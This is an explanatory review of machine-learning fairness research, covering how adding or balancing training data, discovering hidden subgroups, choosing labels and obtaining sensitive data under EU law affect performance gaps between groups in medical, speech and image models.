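The harm depended on the disease. Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is fairly easy to see, and extra data nearly always helped. Pneumonia is harder to see, and extra data often hurt, perhaps because the hospital clue could improve the model's predictions more. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals often helped, but not always when adding the second hospital's data had lowered accuracy. In some cases the balanced model had lower worst-group accuracy than the models trained on one hospital or on unbalanced data from both. If the disease also looks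 different on images from different hospitals, the situation resembles the second causal graph, in which balancing leaves the clue in place.

### The data addition dilemma

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the general trade-off between the size of a training set and its distance from the target population. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 records at a distance of 0.1 from its future patients, and another hospital's records are at a distance of 0.5. If distances averaged, adding 1,500 outside records would raise the combined set's distance to 0.3, and adding 4,500 would raise it to 0.4. Real distance measures do not average this neatly, but Shen and colleagues prove that the distance still grows if the new source is far enough away.

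One test of this idea used records from 12 intensive-care units in the United States to train a model to predict whether a patient would die. With 1,500 training records per hospital, adding data from a second hospital raised the AUROC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. For one hospital, training only on another hospital's data gave a better result than training on its own data.

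To choose sources, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the records of two hospitals apart and averaged its output over the new hospital's records. An average near 0.5 means the hospitals look alike, and one near 1 means they are easy to distinguish. Models trained on one hospital tended to do worse at the other when this score was higher, but the correlation was −0.30, so the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' mix of age, race and sex, or in their death rates, did not predict the drop in performance.

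At one hospital, a model trained on the hospital's own records had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the others left it unchanged. The same strategy had inconsistent effects on patient groups. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 83.3% at a second hospital but lowered it from 75.0% to 50.0% at the first. Shen and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to small samples. About 96% of the first hospital's patients were white, so a test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients.

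### Adding one group's patients from other hospitals

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, returned to the same 12 hospitals to study groups directly. For each hospital they trained a baseline model on 1,000 of its records and tested it on 400. They then tried two kinds of addition:

- Whole sources: 1,000 records from another hospital, with whatever mix of patients it had. As a control, they also added 1,000 more records from the same hospital.
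- Single groups: only the Black patients of another hospital, for example, up to 1,000. Most hospitals had far fewer.

They repeated the experiments with logistic regression, a method based on decision trees and a neural network for sequences.

Added data could raise overall accuracy while lowering it for one group. At one hospital, every added data source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly all of them lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At another, accuracy for Black and "other" patients sometimes fell when the extra records came from the hospital itself.

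Tan and colleagues checked whether three rules of thumb predicted which additions help a group: the increase in the group's share of the data, the number of its patients added, and how similar the added patients were to the group's patients at the target hospital. With logistic regression, none of the three had a statistically significant relation to the group's accuracy, and the results with decision trees were much the same. With the neural network, all three predicted the gains for Black patients but not for the other groups.

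These null results are partly due to imprecise measurement. At a hospital where 7% of patients are Black, a test set of 400 includes about 28 Black patients, so one more correct prediction raises the group's accuracy by 3.6 points. Averaging over five splits of the data helps, but a real gain of two or three points could still go undetected. The experiment shows that developers cannot rely on these rules with samples of this size, which are typical of a single hospital.

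### Predicted deaths and actual deaths

Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in what they call mean discrepancy. It is the difference between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. For a group of $n$ patients with $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives,

$$\text{discrepancy}=\frac{|FP-FN|}{n}\le\frac{FP+FN}{n}=1-\text{accuracy}.$$

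If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths, the discrepancy is 6 points and accuracy cannot exceed 94%. But a model can have no discrepancy and still make errors. If it instead predicts 10 deaths and only three of those patients die, its accuracy is 86%.

After data were added, changes in a group's discrepancy correlated with changes in its accuracy, strongly for the minority groups. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy. However, the correlation is partly arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated from the same two counts. When nearly all errors are of one kind, as is common when few patients die, discrepancy and error are almost equal. Applying the rule also requires a model trained on the new data and labelled test patients from the group, and a developer who has both can measure the group's accuracy directly.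 Discrepancy is more useful for diagnosis, because a large value suggests that the added source has a different death rate from the group's.

Recalibration can also correct such a mismatch by adjusting the model's predicted risks after training. Tan and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which uses a separate set of records, here 200, to learn a curve that converts each predicted risk into an observed frequency without reversing the order of any two patients. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after adding the best, median and worst whole source for each group.

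| Group | Added source | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Black | Median | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Other | Median | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| White | Median | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | 1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that careful data selection and recalibration work best together. Their results clearly support this for white patients, who gained in every row of the table. The best source plus recalibration also gave "other" patients the largest gain in the table. But Black patients did best without recalibration, and with a badly chosen source, recalibration made results worse for both minority groups. This is probably because Tan and colleagues fitted one curve for everybody on 200 records, most of them from white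 patients.

Their comparison is also biased in favour of data selection. They compared the best source without recalibration to the worst source with recalibration, and they picked the best source by its test results. The best of a dozen noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

### A test before paying for new data

A developer can use latent separation to check whether a group is likely to gain from a larger share before collecting anything. The check needs a model that already works on similar data and some labelled examples from both groups:

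1. Run the examples through the model and save the representations just before the last layer.
2. Within each label, make a histogram of each feature for each group, and take half the sum of the absolute differences between the bars. This is the total variation distance for that feature. Alloula and colleagues used 50 bars.
3. Average over features and labels.
4. Repeat the calculation for random splits of the same sizes, and compare.
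5. Do this for every attribute on record, including the device, the site and the type of recording, and rank them.

The fourth step is needed because small samples inflate the distance. If a population is spread evenly over 50 bars, the distance between two random samples of 100 examples from it is typically about 0.4. With 1,000 examples in each sample, it is about 0.13. In the skin data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even random groups had distances above 0.25.

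If an attribute separates the examples no more than a random split does, a larger share for one of its groups will probably not help. Collecting more examples of any kind or improving the labels is then a better use of money. If the separation is clearly larger, a quick experiment can test whether a larger share helps. The developer retrains only the last layer on existing examples, with the group's share at 0%, 50% and 100% and the total held constant, and measures the group's accuracy each time. This tends to understate the effect compared with training the whole network, so even a small gain is worth following up.

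A small sample is enough for a first check of data from another source. The developer can test how easily a classifier tells the two sources apart and compare each group's base rates in them. The next step is to train the model with and without the sample, and then with an equal number of extra examples from the original source, if any are left. Every comparison should use test examples from the people the model will serve, with results scored separately for each group. About 100 test patients from a group are too few, because at 80% accuracy chance alone typically moves the result by 4 points, which is more than the radiology models gained from balancing by view.

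## Choosing the groups and obtaining data about them

The balancing methods need a group label for every training example, and choosing between the trained models also requires group labels on a validation set. Developers usually work with the attributes already recorded in their data and pick groups that show a measured performance gap. But balancing two groups does not necessarily close the gap between them.

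### Balancing the wrong attribute

When Weng and colleagues varied the share of women in chest X-ray training sets, much of the performance gap between the sexes remained. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study that found a more likely cause. The model used chest drains and electrocardiogram wires as signs of disease, and these objects were not equally common in images of men and women. When the researchers balanced the test images by these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

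Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with this structure, from X-rays, handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model has to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading attribute is a pacemaker. In the training set, patients with fluid usually have a pacemaker and patients without fluid usually don't, a pattern that holds for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test set, pacemakers and fluid are unrelated. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, using four remedies (including group DRO and oversampling) and up to 15 ways of dividing the training set into groups.

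On validation images with the same bias as the training set, the accuracy of average-loss training differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by only 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. A developer who followed the larger gap would balance by sex. With 10,000 patients, the training set looks like this:

| | One sex | The other sex |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker fits the rule | 4,750 | 4,000 |
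| Pacemaker breaks the rule | 250 | 1,000 |

Each sex already has 5,000 patients, so balancing by sex gives every patient a weight of 1 and leaves the training set unchanged. Whether a patient has a pacemaker still predicts the label correctly 87.5% of the time. If the developer instead balances the four combinations of pacemaker and label, the 1,250 patients for whom this prediction is wrong get a weight of 4 and the others 0.57. In the reweighted data, having a pacemaker predicts the label no better than chance.

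The next table gives test accuracy (%) for the groups defined by the second attribute (sex, in the X-rays). The figures are averages over the four datasets and over group DRO and oversampling.

| Groups used for balancing | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
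| Both attributes and label | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Balancing by something other than sex alone was therefore the best way to narrow the gap between the sexes. The small losses in the second and third rows are within the variation between runs. Across all four remedies, though, grouping by the second attribute lowered overall AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments, once by 0.14.

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by how closely balancing can bring the training mix to the test mix. The label and the two attributes make eight combinations, each with a share of $\tfrac18$ in the test set. If $p_c$ is the share of combination $c$ in the training set after balancing, the distance is

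$$D=\sum_{c=1}^{8}\tfrac18\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_c}.$$

The two mixes appear in the opposite order in the paper, but its figures fit this formula. $D$ is 0.527 without balancing, and balancing by sex or by random groups leaves it unchanged. Balancing by pacemaker and label lowers it to 0.113. Some distance remains because 1,000 of the 1,250 patients who break the rule are of the same sex. Balancing all eight combinations lowers it to zero. For group DRO and oversampling, the correlation between $D$ and test performance had an absolute value between 0.73 and 0.97.

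The calculation requires knowing the mix of people the model will serve and which attribute it wrongly relies on, and a developer whose model has a real performance gap often knows neither. Alloula and colleagues introduced a single spurious correlation into each dataset, so their results may not apply to gaps caused by bad labels or too few examples. They recommend investigating a model's errors before choosing groups, and leaving the data unchanged if the cause is entirely unknown. In their experiments, dividing the right groups more finely did no harm, and errors in up to a tenth of the group labels made little difference.

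### Sixty combinations, many nearly empty

A developer who doesn't know which attributes matter might want to balance all of them. Suppose a hospital records five age bands, two sexes and six ethnic categories, which make 60 combinations. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly, each combination would have about 167. But if 60% of patients are in the largest ethnic category and 30% are in the largest age band, about 900 women are in both. If 1% are in the smallest category and 6% are in the smallest band, only about 3 women are in both.

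With equal weights for all 60 combinations, each of those 3 women would count 300 times as much as one of the 900. An over-parameterised model could memorise the three and learn little about other women like them. Subsampling to three patients per combination would keep only 180 of the 10,000 records. Weighting cannot help a combination with no patients in it. Language model developers have a compromise for rare languages that also works here, which is to raise each combination's share to a power. With a power of 0.5, each of the three women would count about 17 times as much as one of the 900.

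Measuring gaps between so many combinations is also difficult. The hospital would need 6,000 test patients to have 100 for each combination. Even then, if the model were exactly 80% accurate for every combination, the lowest of the 60 measured accuracies would typically be about 71% by chance.

Balancing each attribute separately is easier than balancing every combination, but it can leave some combinations with very few examples. A set of face photographs can be half women and half darker-skinned people but only 5% darker-skinned women, if lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men each make up 45%. Buolamwini and Gebru found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

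### Dropping and merging small groups

Many researchers avoid small groups by removing them from the data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 publications on fair classification. The most detailed part of their review concerns COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores that US courts used for defendants in one Florida county. It has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications whose handling of race they could reconstruct,

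- 38 discarded some of the groups;
- 20 merged groups, for instance into "African-American" and "Other";
- one kept all six.

Only two groups remained in 53 of the publications. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups only in the publication that used the full data.

Merging groups keeps everybody in the training set but can hide performance gaps between the groups that were merged. Alloula and colleagues cite a study by Movva and colleagues of clinical risk models, in which performance often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them.

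Simson and colleagues also measured how much such choices affect conclusions about fairness. Nine publications had used the same records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing in seven different ways, which differed in the version of the data, the attribute treated as protected (age, job or marital status) and the way people were divided into groups. The researchers trained 13 models under each of the seven arrangements and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across arrangements (mean correlation 0.75), but rankings by fairness, measured by the difference in error rates between groups, were almost unrelated (mean correlation 0.04). A developer's choice of the fairest model would therefore have depended largely on which arrangement they used.

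None of the 36 datasets in the review recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no publication used these attributes to define groups. The publications date from 2021 or earlier, though a smaller check of work from 2023 found largely the same practices.

### Finding groups by voice

Developers without group labels can use an algorithm to look for people the model serves badly. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this for Amazon's voice assistant.

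The simpler one uses postal districts and census data. It picks out ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents share a demographic attribute, and treats every speaker there as a member of the group. The researchers chose the attribute with the largest drop in the recogniser's confidence. The other method ignores demographics:

1. A network turns each speaker's recordings of the wake word, which activates the assistant, into a list of numbers $v_i$ that describes the voice.
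2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. It looks for 50 centres $c_k$ that make $\sum_i\min_k\|v_i-c_k\|^2$ as small as possible.
3. The software ranks the clusters by the recogniser's average confidence in its own transcripts. The lowest tenth become the badly served group.

The group from the voice clusters contained 10% of speakers and had a word error rate 65% higher than everyone else's. The ZIP-code group contained 0.8% of speakers and had a word error rate 41.7% higher. The researchers measured the two gaps on different test sets. They had selected both groups for low confidence, so gaps were to be expected.

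Dheram and colleagues tried remedies only on the ZIP-code group. With a newer recogniser, the gap started at 56.3%. Oversampling, with transcripts from a stronger recogniser, raised the group's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, and the gap fell to 46.2%. The group's word error rate fell by 5%, while that of other speakers rose by 1.6%. Had the other speakers' rate stayed the same, the gap would have been 48.5%, so almost a quarter of the reduction came from worse recognition of their speech.

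Giving the recogniser each speaker's group worked better and cut the gap to 38.5%. Adding oversampling brought no further gain, perhaps because postal districts are a rough guide to speech. A classifier trained to recognise the group from sound alone accepted only 40% of the extra recordings.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

Clustering can also work on images. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They clustered the test images using the model's predictions together with representations from a separate network trained on non-medical pictures and text.

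Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 clusters, but only from 0.80 to about 0.95 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and type of image. Clusters often corresponded to the X-ray's view or to support devices in the image. They had few or mild links with patients' demographics.

Some of the difference in range comes from the method. The share of patients with an enlarged heart varied from 8% to 61% between clusters, which affects accuracy by itself. In the worst cluster, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone, so it correctly identified 98% of patients with the condition but only 2% of those without it. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it was likely to group such images together. This helps find errors but gives little information about which patients are at risk.

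### What the clusters miss

Clusters do not come with a description of their members. Bissoto and colleagues could not explain why the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one cluster and 15% in another with a similar profile. Dheram and colleagues did not analyse who was in their badly served clusters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that groups discovered this way may be "clinically opaque". A developer can still oversample such a group, but cannot easily recruit more people like its members.

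Clustering can also miss a named group. Suppose that a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for a group that makes up 5% of speakers, and 10% wrong for everyone else. If the group's voices are spread evenly over all 50 clusters, every cluster has an error rate of 11% and none stands out. Only a group label would reveal the gap. Clusters can therefore supplement recorded attributes but not replace them.

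### Searching for weak groups during training

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, combine the search for hidden groups with data augmentation for text. Their method trains a model in eight rounds. After some initial training, each round does the following:

1. It describes every training text by a list of numbers for its meaning, joined to the model's current predictions for it.
2. It links texts with similar lists and divides the resulting network into communities, called slices.
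3. It compares the mix of labels in each slice with the mix in the whole training set. If 30% of all reviews but only 10% of those in a slice have one star, the slice lacks one-star reviews.
4. It picks the texts with the missing label that the model finds hardest in that slice, and has a language model rewrite them with new wording and names.
5. It keeps the rewrites that differ most from the original while drawing a similar prediction, and adds them to the training set.

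Rao and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with known groups, such as the company under review or the disaster a tweet described. It had the best worst-group result on all five, but led the next-best method by at most 1.5 points. On the business reviews, worst-group accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 80.0% using random slices and 78.9% using copies instead of rewritten texts. Discovering the slices seems to help a little, and rewriting the texts somewhat more.

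They also measured how closely the slices matched the known groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores were between 0.56 and 0.64 for three datasets and 0.27 for a fourth. The method improved worst-group results on the fourth too, so the slices apparently don't need to match the known groups closely.

None of this establishes that the method would help a demographic group, a question Rao and colleagues leave to future work. Its third step also assumes that every slice should have the same label mix as the whole. If one company really gets fewer one-star reviews, or one group of patients has less of a disease, the added examples would teach the model a false base rate.

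### When EU law allows sensitive data

Group labels are often among the most protected kinds of personal data. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories", which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer who balances a training set by them has to follow only the ordinary rules for personal data.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of other AI systems and models can now use it, and so can deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. For them, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety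 or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The use must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply:

- Bias correction "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data".
- The data are subject to "technical limitations on the re-use of personal data" as well as "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation".
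- Strict controls and records of access keep out everyone except "authorised persons" who have "appropriate confidentiality obligations".
- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- The developer deletes them "once the bias has been corrected" or when their retention period ends, "whichever comes first".
- The developer's records explain why the use was strictly necessary and "why that objective could not be achieved by processing other data".

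A developer who could find and fix a gap with voice clusters may struggle to meet the first of these conditions. Read literally, the fourth would bar the developer from sharing the labels with an outside auditor or a partner hospital, even when pooling records is the only way to get enough patients from a small group. Deleting the labels after a correction protects people, but it also prevents the developer from using them to check whether the gap has returned in the next version of the model.

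The European Commission had proposed the weaker standard "necessary", and the Council and the Parliament strengthened it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A summary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, lists the wider use of sensitive data among the EU data protection authorities' main concerns about the proposal. Criticism continued after the negotiations. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, concludes that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards for such data. The European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) also treats the change as a problem, although disabled people are among those whom bias correction could help.

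The new article allows bias correction but does not require it of most users of the exception. A company that prefers not to know about a gap can therefore choose not to collect the labels.

### Who carries the burden of collection

Collecting more data from a badly served group places a greater burden on its members than on other people. If a developer wants equal numbers of people from two groups that make up 1% and 99% of the population, each member of the smaller group is 99 times as likely to receive a request. If twelve companies each want recordings from 1,000 speakers of a dialect that has 20,000 speakers, they need 12,000 recordings from that community unless they share them.

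Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can increase surveillance of people who already have reason to fear it. In face recognition, better accuracy on a minority's faces also makes its members easier to track. Developers have also often collected data without permission. The celebrity photographs in MS1MV2, for example, came from the web without the informed consent of the people in them.

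Paying volunteers who know what their data are for avoids much of this. The Speech Accessibility Project and the Fair-Speech dataset both worked this way. Paying volunteers also produces better labels, because participants can state their own age, ethnicity or diagnosis, whereas the annotators of FairFace guessed from photographs and Amazon's researchers relied on postal districts. Explicit consent is also a separate legal basis in the EU, so using these data doesn't depend on the exception for bias.

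Collecting data with consent also has problems. Simson and colleagues recommend donation campaigns and citizen science projects for attributes such as religion and disability, but say these need ethical review, advertising through trusted organisations, and infrastructure to control access. Volunteers may differ from the rest of their group, and poorer people may find it hard to refuse a payment that others would see as a small thank-you.

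Synthetic data may reduce the number of people whose consent developers need. Simson and colleagues favour partly synthetic datasets for fairness research for a similar reason, and EU law requires developers to rule out synthetic data before they use sensitive records. But generators learn from real people's data. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, adapted their generator on real CT slices, so using the synthetic patients still depends on permission to use real patients' scans. Developers also need real members of the group to test the finished model, but a few hundred consenting participants may be enough, far fewer than the thousands who might otherwise have to supply the training set.

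## What a smaller gap leaves unsettled about fairness

A developer can choose sensible groups, obtain the data with consent and still narrow the performance gap without helping anyone. The gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, so it shrinks when the higher rate falls or when the lower rate rises.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down for methods that narrow a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Suppose screening software detects 90 of every 100 cancers in group A and 80 of every 100 in group B. Missing ten more of group A's cancers would close the gap, but ten more people would go without treatment. In the 10,000-example case, group B did benefit from 50 corrections, while group A had 60 new mistakes, and people can reasonably disagree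 about that trade.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods for image recognition on 13 attributes in CelebA that they treated as independent of gender, with men and women as the groups. The methods included oversampling, Fair Mixup, fairness penalties and generated images that balanced the dataset in advance. Most of them narrowed the difference between the sexes in the true positive rate, the share of people with an attribute whom the model recognises. But all of the methods lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the one that the model already served worse.

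Their explanation builds on the split of error into noise, bias and variance. Each photograph has a single label, so the data contain no measurable noise, and a large network fits every training photograph, so there is almost no bias. The gap is then roughly

$$|\bar V_A-\bar V_B|,$$

the difference in how badly the model generalises to new people from each group. As with group DRO, a penalty on unequal training errors then has almost nothing to act on. The measured gap can still shrink, because a model that guesses at random recognises equal shares of men and women. Unsuitable synthetic examples, or anything else that makes the network worse, can push it in that direction.

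These results are consistent with the gains from balancing on the blond-hair task, where the groups combined sex and hair colour and balancing weakened a spurious correlation. When an attribute has little to do with gender, there is less correlation for balancing to weaken.

If gaps come from poor generalisation, augmentation should help the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues also tested this. Their method uses a generator that can turn a photograph into a list of numbers and back. As in SMOTE, it picks a point between a photograph's list and those of some neighbours with the same label, then turns that point into a new face. After each training step, the method measures accuracy on a held-out set and generates the next images for the group with the lowest accuracy. The table gives averages over 32 attributes, in percent, for four groups defined by sex and whether the attribute is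 present.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rate between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 images, no generated faces | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| The same, with generated faces for the worst group | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Four groups, 160,000 images, no generated faces | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| The same, with generated faces for everyone | 87.3 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
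| The same, with generated faces for the worst group | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

With two groups, the generated faces slightly raised accuracy for the sex with lower accuracy, but the gap grew. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected this improvement. With four groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points and average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so some groups gained accuracy while others lost it.

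In a separate comparison, ordinary alterations were at least as useful as generated faces. RandAugment, a standard mix of random changes to images, raised worst-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%. Generated faces alone raised it to 89.63%, and the two together raised it to 90.33%.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, which they call levelling up. In the screening example, the rule might require the software to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group. The developer could meet it by lowering the cut-off for group B, which would cause more false alarms in B but leave A's detection rate at 90%, so a five-point gap would remain.

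A minimum detection rate needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, because software that flags everybody detects every cancer. Somebody also has to decide what rate is acceptable, which a rule of equal rates avoids. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the acceptable rate is a better question to argue about. They accept that levelling down might be justifiable in principle, but conclude that researchers rarely measure what they would need to show this, and that it conflicts with several theories of justice. Prioritarianism, for example, gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and levelling down doesn't benefit them.

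### A method said to close the gap at no cost

*New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported that a new training method could close the diagnostic gap "without sacrificing overall accuracy", but added that the gap had narrowed without disappearing. The article was based on a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, which also appeared as a preprint by Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (2025).

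The method trains a model that matches medical images to descriptions. For each image, it computes a margin, which is how much more closely the image matches the correct description than the closest wrong one. A penalty pushes the whole distribution of margins to be similar across groups. Because the penalty applies only during training, the method needs group labels then but not when a doctor uses the model.

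Zhang and colleagues tested it on skin lesions, with six groups defined by age and sex. The gap in the table is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of cancers detected.

| Method | AUROC | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Group DRO | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Oversampling | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| New method | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Reweighting therefore achieved most of the gain. The new method did better on a measure of how far each group's error rates were from the population's (0.058 against 0.081). On skin images from another collection, it narrowed the gap from 0.23 to 0.15, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.77 for average-loss training. This supports the claim that overall performance fell only slightly, though Zhang and colleagues did not report results for reweighting on those images.

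The size of the improvement is less certain. The test set contained only 13 cancers among women aged 40 or under and 8 among men of that age, so one more detection moves a group's rate by 8 or 12 points. Zhang and colleagues also list the missed cancers in each group, and by those counts the largest gap fell from 28 to 20 points, a much smaller drop than from 50 to 26. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs or cut-offs. Missed cancers fell in all six groups, from 64 to 46 in total out of 379, so the method did not narrow the gap by missing more cancers in any group.

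The same discrepancy matters more for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gap between eight groups fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but their counts imply that it rose slightly, from 30 to 32 percentage points. Detection improved from 5% to 8% for white women aged 60 or under and from 35% to 40% for non-white men over 60, so the better-served group gained more. The model still missed 521 of 721 cases.

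A large relative reduction in the gap can also occur in a model that hardly works. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting the accuracy gap between groups by 69%, with an overall accuracy of 53.15%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no diagnosis would be right about half the time and would have no gap. The review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* describes a benchmark of ten fairness methods on nine medical datasets, in which none beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin.

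### When the label is the problem

All of these error rates compare predictions with labels. If the label measures the wrong thing for one group, a model can reach equal accuracy and still treat the groups unequally.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found such a case in software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 49,618 patients, 6,079 of them Black. The software used each patient's predicted health care costs as a stand-in for need. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this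 would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose clinics spend $1,000 a year per unit of illness on patients from group A and $700 on patients from group B, and a programme accepts everyone whose predicted annual cost exceeds $7,000. Patients from A then qualify above 7 units of illness, and patients from B only above 10. If the model's inputs include past bills, it can learn both spending patterns. Training on 5,000 patients from each group would help it learn B's pattern more precisely, and its cost predictions would be equally accurate for both groups. Even with no performance gap, patients from B would still have to be sicker than patients from A to qualify.

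The remedy is a better label, and Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested a way to compare candidate labels before training the final model. They sorted a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, into high and low risk separately by total costs, avoidable costs and number of active chronic conditions. They then used a small neural network to estimate how many examples it would take to learn what each group's high-risk patients have in common.

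When high risk was defined by total costs, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, which suggests that high-risk patients in the two groups were different kinds of patient. When it was defined by chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the label therefore removed a problem that had remained after the sample was balanced by race.

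This check can detect that a label selects dissimilar patients, but it can't establish that a label measures need. Clinics record only the conditions they diagnose, so people who rarely see a doctor may have more conditions than their records show. Some outcomes also have no unbiased substitute. An essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives the example of loans. Whether a disabled person repays a loan depends partly on whether employers discriminate against disabled people, so a lender with perfectly accurate repayment records would still carry that discrimination into its decisions.

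### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even with correct labels, two reasonable definitions of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together. One is equal calibration, which means that in every group, 80% of the people given a predicted risk of 80% are actually sick. The other is equal error rates, which means that across groups, sick people are equally likely to be missed and healthy people are equally likely to get a false alarm.

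Suppose a model assigns everyone a disease risk of either 80% or 20%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people. Half of group A has the disease, as does 32% of group B. Doctors treat the higher score as a positive result.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 50 | 32 |
| People with a score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 are sick | 20, of whom 16 are sick |
| People with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 are sick | 80, of whom 16 are sick |
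| Sick people flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy people flagged | 20% | 6% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, but the model misses half of the sick people in B and a fifth of those in A. To match A's error rates in B, the model would have to flag about 26 sick people and 14 healthy people in B. Only 65% of the people flagged in B would then be sick, so a score of 80% would overstate their risk.

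The conflict follows from simple counting. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $v$ the share of flagged people who are really sick, and TPR and FPR the shares of sick and healthy people whom the model flags. Then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* notes that the only exception is a classifier that is always right. Changing the mix of training data doesn't remove this constraint, because the base rates are those of the people the model is used on.

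Better data can reduce this conflict, however. If the model could assign calibrated scores of 95% and 5% to the same groups, it would flag 95% of the sick people in A and 89% of those in B. The difference would shrink from 30 points to 6, and both groups would be better off. Developers can therefore keep improving predictions without first deciding which criterion matters most.

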